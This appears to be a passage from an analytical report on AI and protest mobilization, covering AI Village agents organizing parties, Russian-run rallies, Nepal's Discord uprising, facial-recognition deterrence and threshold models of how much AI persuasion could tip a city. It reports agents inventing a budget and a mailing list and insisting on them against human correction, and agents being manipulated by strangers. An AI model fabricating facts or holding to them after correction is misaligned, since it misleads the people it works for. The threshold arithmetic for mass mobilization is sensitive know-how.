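The best-documented attempts by AI agents to gather a crowd were two parties. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* describes a Valentine's party that simulated characters planned and attended. Later, in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents with their own computers, internet access and a group chat tried to attract real people.

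| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to organize | About five weeks | Five days |
| Place | Public park | Hired venue |
| Known sign-ups | 8, two days before | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

In 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that one agent invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although several humans told them it had never existed. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days before the staff told them to give up and pick a park. (The recap counts 23 guests, and AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* about 25.)

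A year later, newer agents were much better at logistics. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, an AI-written summary that may contain errors, they had a date, a venue and a sign-up page on the first day, and one caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers. A human event organizer, Larissa Schiavo, had suggested two venues and signed the rental agreement. Guests didn't have to find a room or agree on a date. But only about one in five of the people who signed up came, so better logistics did not produce a larger crowd. The comparison isn't fair, because the second party had much less notice.

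The agents also did a little to match people to roles. In 2025, one agent emailed two people who had signed up to ask whether they would help on the day. Both agreed, but Schiavo had already volunteered in reply to another agent's tweet. Such matching saves volunteers from working out where they would be useful.

The agents were less reliable when plans failed. In 2025, one rewrote a missing part of the story while the audience waited, and in 2026 another covered for an agent that had stopped responding. But one agent took 69 seconds to respond to its cue, and three confidently gave different wrong answers when a guest held up a coat hanger. Such delays and errors are tolerable at a party but would be dangerous if marchers needed to know which street was safe. On the day of the 2026 event, one agent also became unavailable when Anthropic suspended access to its model because of a US export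 control directive. A movement that relied on a commercial model could similarly lose its organizer just before a march.

### Rallies arranged from St Petersburg

Humans have also organized rallies they could not attend. In 2016, employees of the Internet Research Agency, the company behind the Russian Twitter campaign, posed as Americans to promote rallies in the United States while working from St Petersburg, and they recruited real Americans to run them. Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference found that some of these rallies drew few or no people, while others drew hundreds.

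In Houston that May, the operatives promoted a protest outside an Islamic centre and a counter-protest across the street. About a dozen people came to the first and several dozen to the second. The largest crowd, which press reports put at 5,000 to 10,000 people, was at a march against Donald Trump in New York on 12 November. But Trump had just won the presidential election and Americans were already protesting in many cities, so many of the New York marchers would probably have found another march.

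Like the agents in San Francisco, the Russian operatives needed a local person to be there on the day. AI agents could do the remote work more cheaply and so attempt more rallies. But cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle in Houston, where Senator Richard Burr put the operatives' spending at about $200. The operatives could advertise a rally to many people who had no strong reason to attend.

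### Nepal and Morocco in 2025

No protest in 2026 appears to have relied on AI agents for a substantial part of its organizing. The big youth protests in Nepal and Morocco in 2025 didn't either, though their organizers worked largely online.

Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* uses messages from a server on Discord, a chat platform, to reconstruct the uprising that followed. Volunteers opened the server on the night of 7 September, hours before a planned protest in Kathmandu. By midnight, members had built a website and circulated a document that divided volunteers into teams, including medics, legal liaisons and clean-up crews. One member complained that only 217 people were online and asked what so few could do. Another replied that this was decent for the night before and predicted a turnout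 of about 2,000. By ten the next morning, a member at the scene was reporting more than 2,000 people.

People did nearly all of this themselves. The AI contributions on record are small, such as a picture that combined Nepal's flag with a pirate flag from a manga series. After the government fell, the army asked the protesters who should lead the country. Charter97's *The Times* (2025), a summary of that newspaper's reporting, describes ChatGPT suggesting four candidates to the forum. Its headline exaggerates by crediting ChatGPT with choosing the leader. Members debated a shortlist of five and then voted. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won with 3,833 of 7,713 votes.

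In Morocco, a Discord server called GenZ 212 grew to well over 100,000 members within weeks. Members used it to coordinate protests over hospitals and schools from late September, and to discuss and vote on what to do next. There is no good evidence that AI did much of the organizing.

AI agents could have saved Nepal's organizers only a few hours of logistics, because a few hundred people with phones had done the work in an evening. The organizers lacked control over the protesters. As some pushed towards parliament on 8 September, a moderator asked everyone to fall back. About eight minutes later, members began reporting gunfire. Nineteen people died that day, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the final toll at 74.

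That night thousands of people an hour joined the server, far too many for its moderators. Some members called for restraint, while others asked for ministers' addresses or called for police officers' homes to be burned. Crowds later attacked properties that members had marked on shared maps. An AI agent could have read every message and alerted moderators to threats, but it could also have compiled the list of targets faster.

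### "I will if enough others will"

In conditional commitment, people pledge to act only if enough others pledge too. AI agents might provide a way to act on everyone's conditions at once, which a chat server does not.

Suppose five tenants are considering a rent strike. Two will strike if at least two others do, two need at least three others, and the fifth will never strike. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody starts. Now suppose each tenant privately tells a trusted service her threshold, and the service looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. It finds four tenants, each of whom would strike with three others, and tells them all at the same time. They can strike together without anyone going first, and nobody's threshold has changed.

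A cascade that starts with no participants stops at the lowest stable equilibrium, but conditional pledges, in which people commit to act if enough others do, can take a group straight to the highest. In Granovetter's example where thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, pledges could bring in nearly 100 participants instead of about 4. If the service collecting the pledges announces the result to everyone at once, it also creates the common knowledge that Chwe considered essential.

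None of this requires AI. On PledgeBank, a British website launched in 2005, people promised to do something if a stated number of others promised to do it too. More than 10,000 people used it to pledge that they would refuse to register for a national identity card. Such websites usually give everyone the same simple condition. An AI agent acting for one person could set a more exact one, such as that she will march if three of her friends and 500 other people do, but not if the total passes 50,000. Such conditions could suit both people who follow their friends and people who, like many of the Hong Kong students, are put off by a large crowd. The agent could also change the condition if the police announced a ban, and keep it private until enough other people's conditions matched. Nobody appears to have used agents this way for a protest.

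The scheme depends on people keeping their promises. If one of the four tenants backs out, each of the others has only two companions. At least one then drops out, and the strike collapses. By 2016, 20,000 libertarians had pledged to move to New Hampshire if that many others would, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. If people kept their pledges to protest only as often as those who signed up for the second AI Village party did, the woman with a threshold of 499 would need to see more than 2,300 pledges before she could expect 499 others to show up.

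The service would also have to exclude fake pledges, since one operator could use AI personas to create a false appearance of consensus. Checking that every pledge comes from a real person makes anonymity harder to protect, and police who obtained the list of names and thresholds would know whom to arrest first.

If agents discussed a decision instead of simply comparing conditions, they might reach one their users did not want. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities in which AI agents with personas exchanged messages over eight rounds. The agents usually started with weak opinions and became more committed as they talked. On political statements, their opinions often drifted to the right. The models were fairly small, so others may not drift in the same direction. But an agent sent to express a user's mild interest in a march might promise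 much more than the user intended.

### Trust, informers and staying power

Even when a pledge count is accurate, people who act on it are relying on strangers. Participants in the Harvard workshop agreed that AI could not replace personal relationships. Chenoweth and colleagues cite research finding that movements with deep community roots mobilize people more easily and are more likely to succeed. Trust in the technology also varies between activist communities, so an agent that helps one group may put off another.

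Strangers may also be informers. Nepal's moderators claimed that party operatives had infiltrated the march on parliament, but nobody could check. AI agents give informers another way to infiltrate a movement, because they can try to trick the agent that holds the membership list. In the 2025 AI Village, strangers distracted the agents for hours with material about liberating AI, and AI Digest called the agents surprisingly vulnerable to such manipulation. Newer agents may be harder to fool, but one mistake would do much more harm in a movement facing a secret police force.

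Governments can use the same AI models. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings that state-linked groups used its model Claude for surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents abroad. The Human Rights Foundation offers activists a model that runs in protected hardware so the company operating the computers cannot read their messages, though this does not protect them from informers within the group.

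An agent's errors could also affect many people at once. In Nepal, human members of the server advised protesters to wear school uniforms, which organizers thought would keep them safe, and many of those shot dead were wearing them. If thousands of people in different cities asked the same chatbot what to wear, they could all get the same bad advice, with no rival organizer to suggest something else.

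Easy organizing can also leave a movement weak after it has gathered a crowd, as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, sound equipment and food, and in the process learned to make decisions together and settle disputes. A movement that assembles through social media can fill a square in days without acquiring those abilities. When the government changes tactics or offers to negotiate, the movement may have no accepted way to choose a response. If governments understand this, a crowd of a given size should worry them less than it once did, because it is weaker evidence of what the organizers can do next.

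AI agents could make this problem worse by removing still more of the shared work. Chenoweth and colleagues note that routine tasks may be how newcomers become skilled organizers. They also note that agents could instead free organizers from paperwork and give them more time with people. The outcome will depend partly on how organizers use that time. An agent can write a meeting's minutes, but if it also settles the arguments, members get no practice at doing so.

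Nepal's uprising partly supports Tufekci. The protesters didn't need staying power to remove the prime minister, who resigned within two days, but they still needed some way to decide what came next. Fewer than 8,000 people voted in the Discord poll, in a country with nearly 19 million registered voters. Before Nepal's 2026 election, Chatham House's *Nepal’s general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026) pointed out that a mass movement's broad demands may be too vague for a politician to build a platform on.

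Researchers paid students in Hong Kong to attend one march, and new friendships seem to have brought some of them back a year later. This gives some reason for optimism about movements that AI agents help to assemble, because people riding buses booked by an agent can still get to know one another on the way.

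## Can AI also make mobilization harder?

Safety in numbers depends on how many people the police can punish. The woman has a threshold of 499 because she accepts a one-in-ten risk of arrest and the police can arrest 50 people. If cameras and face-matching software let them track down 500 people afterwards, her threshold rises to 4,999. If they can identify and punish a fifth of the participants however many there are, no crowd is big enough for her. Granovetter's rioters attract one another because each new participant lowers the risk to the others. AI surveillance could raise that risk and also stop it from falling as the crowd grows.

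### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial recognition companies. Agencies bought more after unrest, so the places with the most AI also tend to have the most unrest. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works.

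The researchers used the weather to get around this. They used a statistical procedure to pick out the weather conditions, such as thunder, that best predicted whether a place would see unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. These conditions had a smaller effect on unrest where security agencies already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and one standard deviation more of both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

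Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were a choice, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways that affected the results. The estimate of a quarter also just misses the usual 5% significance level in the simplest version of the analysis. The data count events rather than participants, and only about a quarter of those events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, though the results were similar for each type.

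The study can't show whether AI frightened ordinary people or helped the police stop a few activists. In a threshold model, stopping a few people can be enough to prevent mass mobilization. If the police recognize the person with threshold 1 on the way to Granovetter's first square and turn him back, no one joins the instigator.

### Expecting others to stay at home

Surveillance can also lower perceived turnout. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, asked students at two Chinese universities to imagine a housing dispute with their university in which they could complain online to the Ministry of Education. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading that the university was monitoring students digitally, that it was using informers, or that it did not know who was taking part.

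On average, students expected about 44% of their hall to join in. Digital surveillance lowered that figure by 15.8 percentage points, and informers lowered it by 17.9. Digital surveillance also made students less willing to take part, apparently because they expected fewer others to join and not because they trusted one another less. But Xu had reminded them that more participants would make success more likely, which built in a reason to join when others do (strategic complements). Students like those in Hong Kong, who were more likely to march when they expected fewer others, might have reacted differently.

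### Fines in Georgia, cameras in Delhi

After Georgia's disputed election in October 2024 and its government's decision to suspend talks on joining the European Union, people protested outside the parliament in Tbilisi every day for more than 580 days. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* reports that the protests continued even though the police used water cannon and rubber bullets and detained at least 486 people in November and December 2024.

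Then people began to receive fines for blocking roads, often weeks or months after cameras had caught them. The penalty had risen tenfold to 5,000 lari (about €1,620). The interior ministry had facial recognition software from a Moscow company that could match faces to civil registry photographs. One protester estimated that the authorities could once monitor perhaps 2,000 people but could now monitor any number. At first supporters paid one another's fines, and getting one felt "almost like a badge". Protesters said turnout fell sharply after the government seized the accounts of the funds that collected money for the fines. A campaigner quoted by Kyiv Post in March 2025 also blamed the fines for dwindling crowds.

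These are the impressions of a few people, and much else changed at the same time. The government also made it a crime to block a road or cover one's face at a protest, and most movements shrink after months of daily effort. The cameras probably mattered because protesters caught on film could be punished. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia Repressive Laws Effectively Criminalize Peaceful Protests* (2025) says convictions often rest on surveillance footage, and Grzebyk's *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights* (2026) concluded that high fines and detention had unduly restricted freedom of assembly. Even so, hundreds of people or more were still gathering every evening in June 2026.

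In Delhi, heavy surveillance did not prevent a mass protest. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes student demonstrations over a leaked medical entrance exam in June and July 2026. AI-enabled cameras lined the streets, drones circled, and a police van compared faces with police databases in real time. Tens of thousands of students came anyway, and the protests lasted for weeks. Nobody knows how many others stayed at home. Delhi Police have since planned more AI-equipped vans and a network of facial recognition cameras, according to *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026).

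The police told India's Supreme Court that they had matched only criminal records, according to Organiser's *Delhi Police tells SC only criminal records were matched* (2026). A student at the protest had no way to check that, and she is deterred by the risk she perceives. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, an officer in a helicopter told the crowd, "I have all of you on camera. I'm going to come to your house." Biometric Update's *Police, federal video surveillance of anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles raise alarms* reports that many people took this as a real threat. Such a threat loses its force if the police don't follow through. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk.

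### Deleting the invitation

Censorship can stop people from hearing about a protest. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors reached them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors were mainly trying to prevent collective action. According to Lantern's summary, they removed about 80% of posts about events that might bring people together, whether the posts attacked or supported the state, and about 10% of posts on other topics.

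*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) disputes the conclusion that criticism does not matter to the censors. It points out that many of the sampled posts concerned issues on which the government was consulting the public and would naturally tolerate complaints. This objection does not challenge the other half of the finding, that posts with potential for collective action are especially likely to be censored. A government that censors this way can learn what people are angry about while preventing them from finding out who else would act.

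*Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King 2014) estimated that about 200,000 people were doing this censorship by hand. Language models could do much of it faster and catch coded invitations that contain no forbidden words. There is little public evidence on how much of the work they have taken over.

Chatbots can extend censorship to private questions. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots' answers to uphold "core socialist values". When journalists tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, it declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Nobody seems to have measured whether such refusals affect turnout. A bland answer that no protest is planned might keep more people at home than a refusal would, because users can infer from a refusal that there is something to hide.

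Governments can also bury news under filler instead of deleting it, and AI makes filler very cheap to produce. Filler works even if nobody reads it, unlike the fake comments in the campaigns that OpenAI caught. A thousand irrelevant posts under a protest's hashtag can hide the one that gives the meeting place.

### Talking people out of it

No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can persuade people not to protest. In one respect this should be easier than persuading them to go, because staying home takes no action. Most of the Hong Kong students who planned to march in 2016 stayed away without any persuasion from the researchers. But committed protesters may not want to discuss their plans with a government's chatbot.

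China already employs people to have such conversations. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, describes neighbourhood agents who patrol, visit residents and settle complaints. Many receive a monthly score out of ten and lose two to five points if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Guo found that both cameras and agents reduced protests, but only having more agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. The agents know the residents, so they can reassure some and warn others. An AI could hold far more conversations at once, but it might work less well if residents listen to the agents mainly because the agents can get a problem fixed or cause trouble for a family.

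Another approach is to discredit the organizers. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* reports that in 2025 state-linked accounts circulated a deepfake video of Rushan Abbas, who founded the Campaign for Uyghurs. Followers who lose faith in an organizer may stay home even if they care about the cause as much as before.

Accurate information can also reduce turnout. If people respond as they did in the Hong Kong and German climate-strike experiments, a government might reduce turnout more by publicizing a forecast of high turnout than by belittling the march.

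### When nobody believes the crowd is real

If people doubt every image and account, real turnout stops informing them. Some have already dismissed real crowds in Boston and Detroit as old footage or AI fakes. Suppose the people in Granovetter's crowd with a standard deviation of 13 hear about the riot only through reports, and believe in only four of every five rioters reported. Then

r(t+1) = F(0.8 × r(t)),

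and the riot stops at about six people instead of growing to nearly 100. Most crowds would be less sensitive than this one. People who can see the street for themselves would also have less reason to discount what they saw.

General distrust can help or hurt a government. It weakens official claims that a march was tiny, and where expecting a large turnout discourages people from joining, disbelieving reports of one could lead more of them to protest. In Edmond's model, though, less reliable information helps a government survive. Distrust would also weaken the signal that Lohmann thought brought down East Germany's government, because a march of 70,000 reveals little to people who think the pictures are fake.

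Surveillance can make this worse, because people who hide from it also become harder for their allies to recognize. In Tbilisi, protesters wore masks to defeat the cameras and then could not pick out their friends in the crowd, which made one of them anxious at the daily protests. Movements that use anonymous accounts to hide from the police online have the same problem, since an account could belong to an ally, an informer or an AI agent.

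### When repression brings people out

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament restricted gatherings for LGBT rights and legalized facial recognition to identify attendees, as Human Rights Watch's *Budapest Pride 2025* (2025) describes. The authorities put up extra cameras before the Budapest Pride march on 28 June, and marchers risked fines of up to 200,000 forints ($586). Turnout estimates range from about 100,000, in OPB's *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary's ban* (2025), to 180,000 to 200,000, in International IDEA's *Hungary* (2025). By either estimate, it was the largest Pride march held in the city up to then.

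The ban probably increased turnout because it turned an annual march into a test of the government. The opposition leader Péter Magyar, quoted in Telex's *Despite ban, Budapest Pride bigger than ever* (2025), credited Prime Minister Viktor Orbán with mobilizing the crowd against himself. But the city's mayor had declared the march a municipal event to shield it from the ban, and the police did not intervene. Many people may have thought the risk was small and that nobody would process 100,000 fines. The turnout therefore doesn't show that people will defy surveillance when punishment is likely.

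A crackdown makes joining a protest riskier, but it can also make people angry enough to accept more risk. Thresholds rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. One Georgian winemaker's life changed when he saw a police officer break a friend's bones, and he was still protesting after three fines.

Surveillance may anger people less than violence or informers do. In Xu's experiment, informers lowered students' approval of the university by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, while digital surveillance had no significant effect. But Chen and Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) found, in two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China, that support for surveillance fell when people learned that the state used it for mass monitoring or to repress dissidents. Support fell most for smartphone monitoring. Both experiments measured approval, and people who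 disapprove may still be too frightened to protest.

This leaves a government with a dilemma, because cameras deter people only if they know about them, but may anger people who see them as a tool of repression. Georgia's fines came close to avoiding this dilemma because they reached people privately, weeks after the event, and produced no pictures of beatings that might prompt others to protest. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) quotes an MIT economist as saying that autocracies with such technology "may end up looking less violent".

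### What tips the balance in a given country

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* finds that technology transfers from the Chinese company Huawei helped autocracies repress people online but had no such effect in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Established democracies also use surveillance AI. Police in London first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* warns that such systems are hard to dismantle once built, so a less restrained government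 could later inherit them.

Control of platforms and chatbots matters in a similar way. The 2011 protests caught the Russian authorities unprepared, but a government that can tell a company what its chatbot should say about a planned march has little to fear from the chatbot helping protesters with logistics, unless activists can run their own model.

The effect also depends on how dangerous protest already is and why people accept the danger. A large fine can make almost everyone reconsider marching where it is legal and low-risk. If the police already shoot at crowds, cameras add little to the danger on the day, but they can identify people who would once have been anonymous in a large crowd. This may matter less to people who march to show their commitment, like some of the Hong Kong students, than to those who were counting on the crowd to hide them.

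Finally, opponents need some way to check one another's intentions. Digital surveillance may interfere with this less than informers do. In Xu's experiment, it lowered students' trust in their hallmates by 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.4 for informers. Workmates or members of a church can still ask one another face to face whether they are going to a protest, and will notice who doesn't turn up. People who know one another only online can't easily do that, so AI surveillance and AI fakes together are likely to hurt their movements most.

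## How large would an AI effect have to be to tip a population?

Nobody has measured how far AI can move people's thresholds, but Granovetter's equation can show how far it would have to move them to turn a small protest into a mass one. In an invented example, a city of a million people has thresholds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The spreadsheet formula NORM.DIST(8, 25, 10, TRUE) gives 0.045, so 4.5% of people have thresholds of 8% or lower.

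| Participation now (%) | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 8.4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part next round (%) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
| Shortfall (points) | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | none |

Participation settles at about 0.8% of the city, or 7,700 people, and the tipping point is about 14.4%. Between those levels, fewer people are willing to participate than are already participating, so the crowd shrinks. The gap is largest, at 3.55 percentage points, when 8.4% of the city is participating.

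### Four changes that tip the city

Suppose AI lowers everyone's threshold by b points. The equation becomes r(t+1) = F(r(t) + b), and participation keeps growing only if F(r + b) exceeds r at every level on the way up. If x = r + b, this condition becomes b > x − F(x). The right-hand side is the shortfall in the table, so b must exceed 3.55 points.

| Fall in every threshold (points) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
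|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where participation settles (%) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 | nearly 100 |

A fall of 3.6 points tips the population, but it takes about 50 rounds because the crowd barely grows as it passes the point where it is closest to stalling. A fall of 5 points brings nearly everyone out in eight rounds.

Inflating perceived turnout by b points has the same effect, because someone with threshold T then joins when r + b ≥ T, or r ≥ T − b. AI could therefore tip this city by convincing everyone that turnout was about 36,000 higher than it was. Harris and Topaz use the same subtraction in their model of harmful institutions, where a person's net threshold is her own threshold minus the pressure on her from rules and norms.

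AI might instead have a strong effect on only some people. If a share s of the city has its thresholds lowered by 10 points, the next round's participation is (1 − s)F(r) + sF(r + 10). The hardest point for the protest to get past is now about 5.6% participation, where 2.6% of the unaffected people and 17.4% of the affected ones are willing to take part. If s is 20%, just under 5.6% of the city is willing, and the protest stalls. If s is 21%, 5.7% is willing, and the protest grows to include nearly everyone. This lowers the city's average threshold by only 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 when AI affects everyone equally. A smaller average drop is enough in this example because a strong effect on a few people makes more of the city willing to join a small protest.

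Finally, AI could turn some people into instigators. If a randomly chosen share a of the population will act whatever others do, the equation is r(t+1) = a + (1 − a)F(r(t)), the form that Ishikawa and Fontanari use for their committed starting group. The required a is largest at r = 8.6%, where F is 5.05%, so a must be more than (8.6 − 5.05)/(100 − 5.05), or about 3.74% (37,400 people). Ishikawa and Fontanari's own example, with a different spread of thresholds, required 11.1%, so neither figure is a general rule.

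Chance makes these boundaries less exact in small groups. Among 1,000 people drawn at random from the city, the number with thresholds of 8.4% or lower would typically vary by about seven, which moves the required fall in thresholds by about 0.7 points either way. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) studies the rare cascades that happen only because a population has, by chance, an unusually favorable mix of thresholds. Their probability shrinks exponentially as the population grows, so they are very unlikely in a city of a million.

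### The same changes in another city

If the average threshold rises to 40% and the standard deviation stays at 10 points, about 30 of the city's million people protest. Lowering every threshold by 3.6 points, or inflating perceived turnout by as much, raises that to about 140. Lowering thresholds by 10 points for 21% of people raises it to about 310. If 3.8% of the city become instigators, those 38,000 people draw in only about 140 others. Every threshold would have to fall by 18.6 points to tip this city.

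The spread of thresholds matters as much as the average. From a starting point of 25%, the mean must fall by 0.3 points to tip the population if the standard deviation is 12 points, and by 7.0 points if the standard deviation is 8.

Current turnout doesn't show how close a city is to tipping. A city with a mean threshold of 40% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points would have 7,700 protesters, like the first city, but its thresholds would have to fall by 9.3 points instead of 3.6 before it tipped. An AI system that lowered thresholds equally in both cities could therefore set off an uprising in the first and have no noticeable effect in the second.

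### When some people avoid a big crowd

So far, nobody in these cities is put off by a large crowd, but the Hong Kong students were less likely to march when they expected more people to march. Suppose 30% of people in the first city have ordinary thresholds but stay home if they expect more than 5% of the city to be out. Everyone expects the same turnout as in the last round.

Lowering all thresholds by 5 points would have brought nearly everyone out. Now participation climbs to 2.7%, 4.2% and then 5.7%, at which point the 30% stay home and participation starts to fall. Once it drops below 5%, they come back and it rises again. Participation keeps moving between about 4.7% and 6.7%, well short of the tipping point.

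Inflating perceived turnout by 5 points has even less effect. The people who avoid crowds believe from the start that more than 5% of the city is out, so they never come, and participation settles at 3.4%. Lower thresholds and inflated perceived turnout therefore have the same effect only if nobody avoids crowds. Either change would have to reach about 5.4 points to tip this city, and even then 30% of people would stay at home.

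### Why a petition effect is not a threshold effect

These figures are not directly comparable with the 19.7-point rise in petition signing that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. That rise is the extra share of people who acted, whereas a fall in thresholds is a change in how many others each person needs to see acting before they join. We therefore can't conclude from the petition result that AI is already several times more powerful than it needs to be to tip a population.

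The same rise in action can correspond to very different falls in thresholds. In the first city, 0.6% of people would act if nobody else did, and every threshold would have to fall by 16.7 points to raise that share by 19.7 points. If a quarter of the city were already acting, half the population would be willing to act, and a fall of 5.2 points would produce the same rise. The petition experiments don't show which case they resemble more, because none of them varied how many other people had signed.

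More people can act even when thresholds rise. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked 399 people whether they would adopt various products if none, one, two, three or all of four other participants had adopted them. The products were lotteries with money at stake. Hiding half of the information about a product's chances made people 4.2 percentage points more likely to adopt it at some level of support, but those who would adopt it needed, on average, one more of the four others to do so first. Uncertainty made the product worth considering and gave people more reason to look at what others did. About 7% of the answers fitted no threshold, because people would adopt with some number of others but not with more. Choosing a lottery is very different from joining a riot, but the experiment shows that researchers have to measure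 thresholds separately from how many people are willing to act.

### What it would take to get from a conversation to a crowd

A more generous approach is to treat every extra signer as a new instigator. The first city needs 3.74% of its people to become instigators. If one conversation in five produces an instigator, about 19% of the city, or 190,000 people, would have to talk to the AI.

The first obstacle is getting people to talk to the chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes a test in which advertisements on Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered people $1 to chat with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. At that rate, an advertisement that reached everyone in the city would start about 8,800 conversations and create about 1,700 instigators, less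 than a twentieth of the number needed. Money is a smaller problem, because the 73 conversations cost about $3.70 each, so 190,000 would cost around $700,000 if enough people were willing. People who respond to a movement they already support might be easier to engage than these strangers were.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that this is the usual pattern. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The petition results fit this pattern, since the best of the eight strategies produced only about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst. A company with a popular chatbot already reaches many people, but the subject would still have to come up in conversation. It never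 did for four in ten users in the covert group that Velez and colleagues studied.

How much the action demands of people matters just as much. If only one in ten of the extra signers would also march (a guess), talking to everyone in the city would create instigators equal to 2% of the population, and participation would settle at about 3.5%.

The effect also has to last until the protest can grow without it. With thresholds 5 points lower, participation in the first city passes the tipping point in the sixth round. If the effect disappears after five rounds, when 10.8% are protesting, the protest shrinks back to where it began. If it disappears after six rounds, when 18% are protesting, the protest keeps growing. If the effect fades by a fifth each round, participation never gets above 3.4%. Rounds might be hours in a riot and weeks in a movement like Leipzig's.

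Opponents can use AI too. If one side lowers thresholds by 5 points and its rivals raise them by 2, the net fall is 3 points and participation settles at 2.6%, so the rivals can stop the movement with less than half its persuasive power. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) models a contest in which a government issues propaganda and an opposition leader responds. The opposition responds more intensely when citizens have more precise private information, and governments then need to be stronger to survive. The outcome therefore depends partly on what citizens can find out for themselves, which subtracting one side's effect from the other's does not capture.

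### What published models assume

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, come closest to putting AI into a threshold model. They gave two language models the same choices that people had faced in earlier experiments, about which carbon-capture policy to support and which messaging app to use, and found that the models generally had lower thresholds than people. In the policy experiment, friends' support accounted for about 51% of the weight in one model's choices and 13% in people's. In simulated social networks where AI agents made up a fifth of participants, support for the policies was 1.14 times as high as in all-human networks, and 2.22 times as many participants switched apps.

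These totals include the AI agents' own choices, which makes sense for an app but not for a march, because an AI agent that "joins" a protest adds to perceived turnout without adding anyone to the street. Hitz and colleagues also assume that people give an AI contact the same weight as a human one, and they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are long out of date.

Other models describe gradual shifts in opinion. In *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026), bots pull the people connected to them towards a fixed view and can't be influenced in return. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* has no bots but lets AI rewrite some users' posts, and the average opinion moves further as the share of those users grows. Neither model includes a decision to join or a threshold for joining, so they can't show how many people a small shift in opinion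 would mobilize.

Models of stubborn minorities do have tipping points. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of work by physicists, describes populations that can settle on either of two opinions until the share of "zealots", who never change theirs, passes a critical level. Most people then adopt the opinion with more zealots. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds a similar tipping point when stubborn agents join a population made up entirely of AI. In both cases, as in the 3.74% calculation, a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and disappear. But changing an opinion in these models carries no risk, and an AI agent's tendency to conform is weak evidence of a person's willingness to face the police.

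*Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and may want different policies later. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves public opinion towards a polarized state faster, because from there it can push support across the majority line at little cost whenever its aims change. The threshold in this model is a voting rule, so the model doesn't predict protests. It suggests, though, that someone who can afford to tip a population might prefer to keep it near that threshold.

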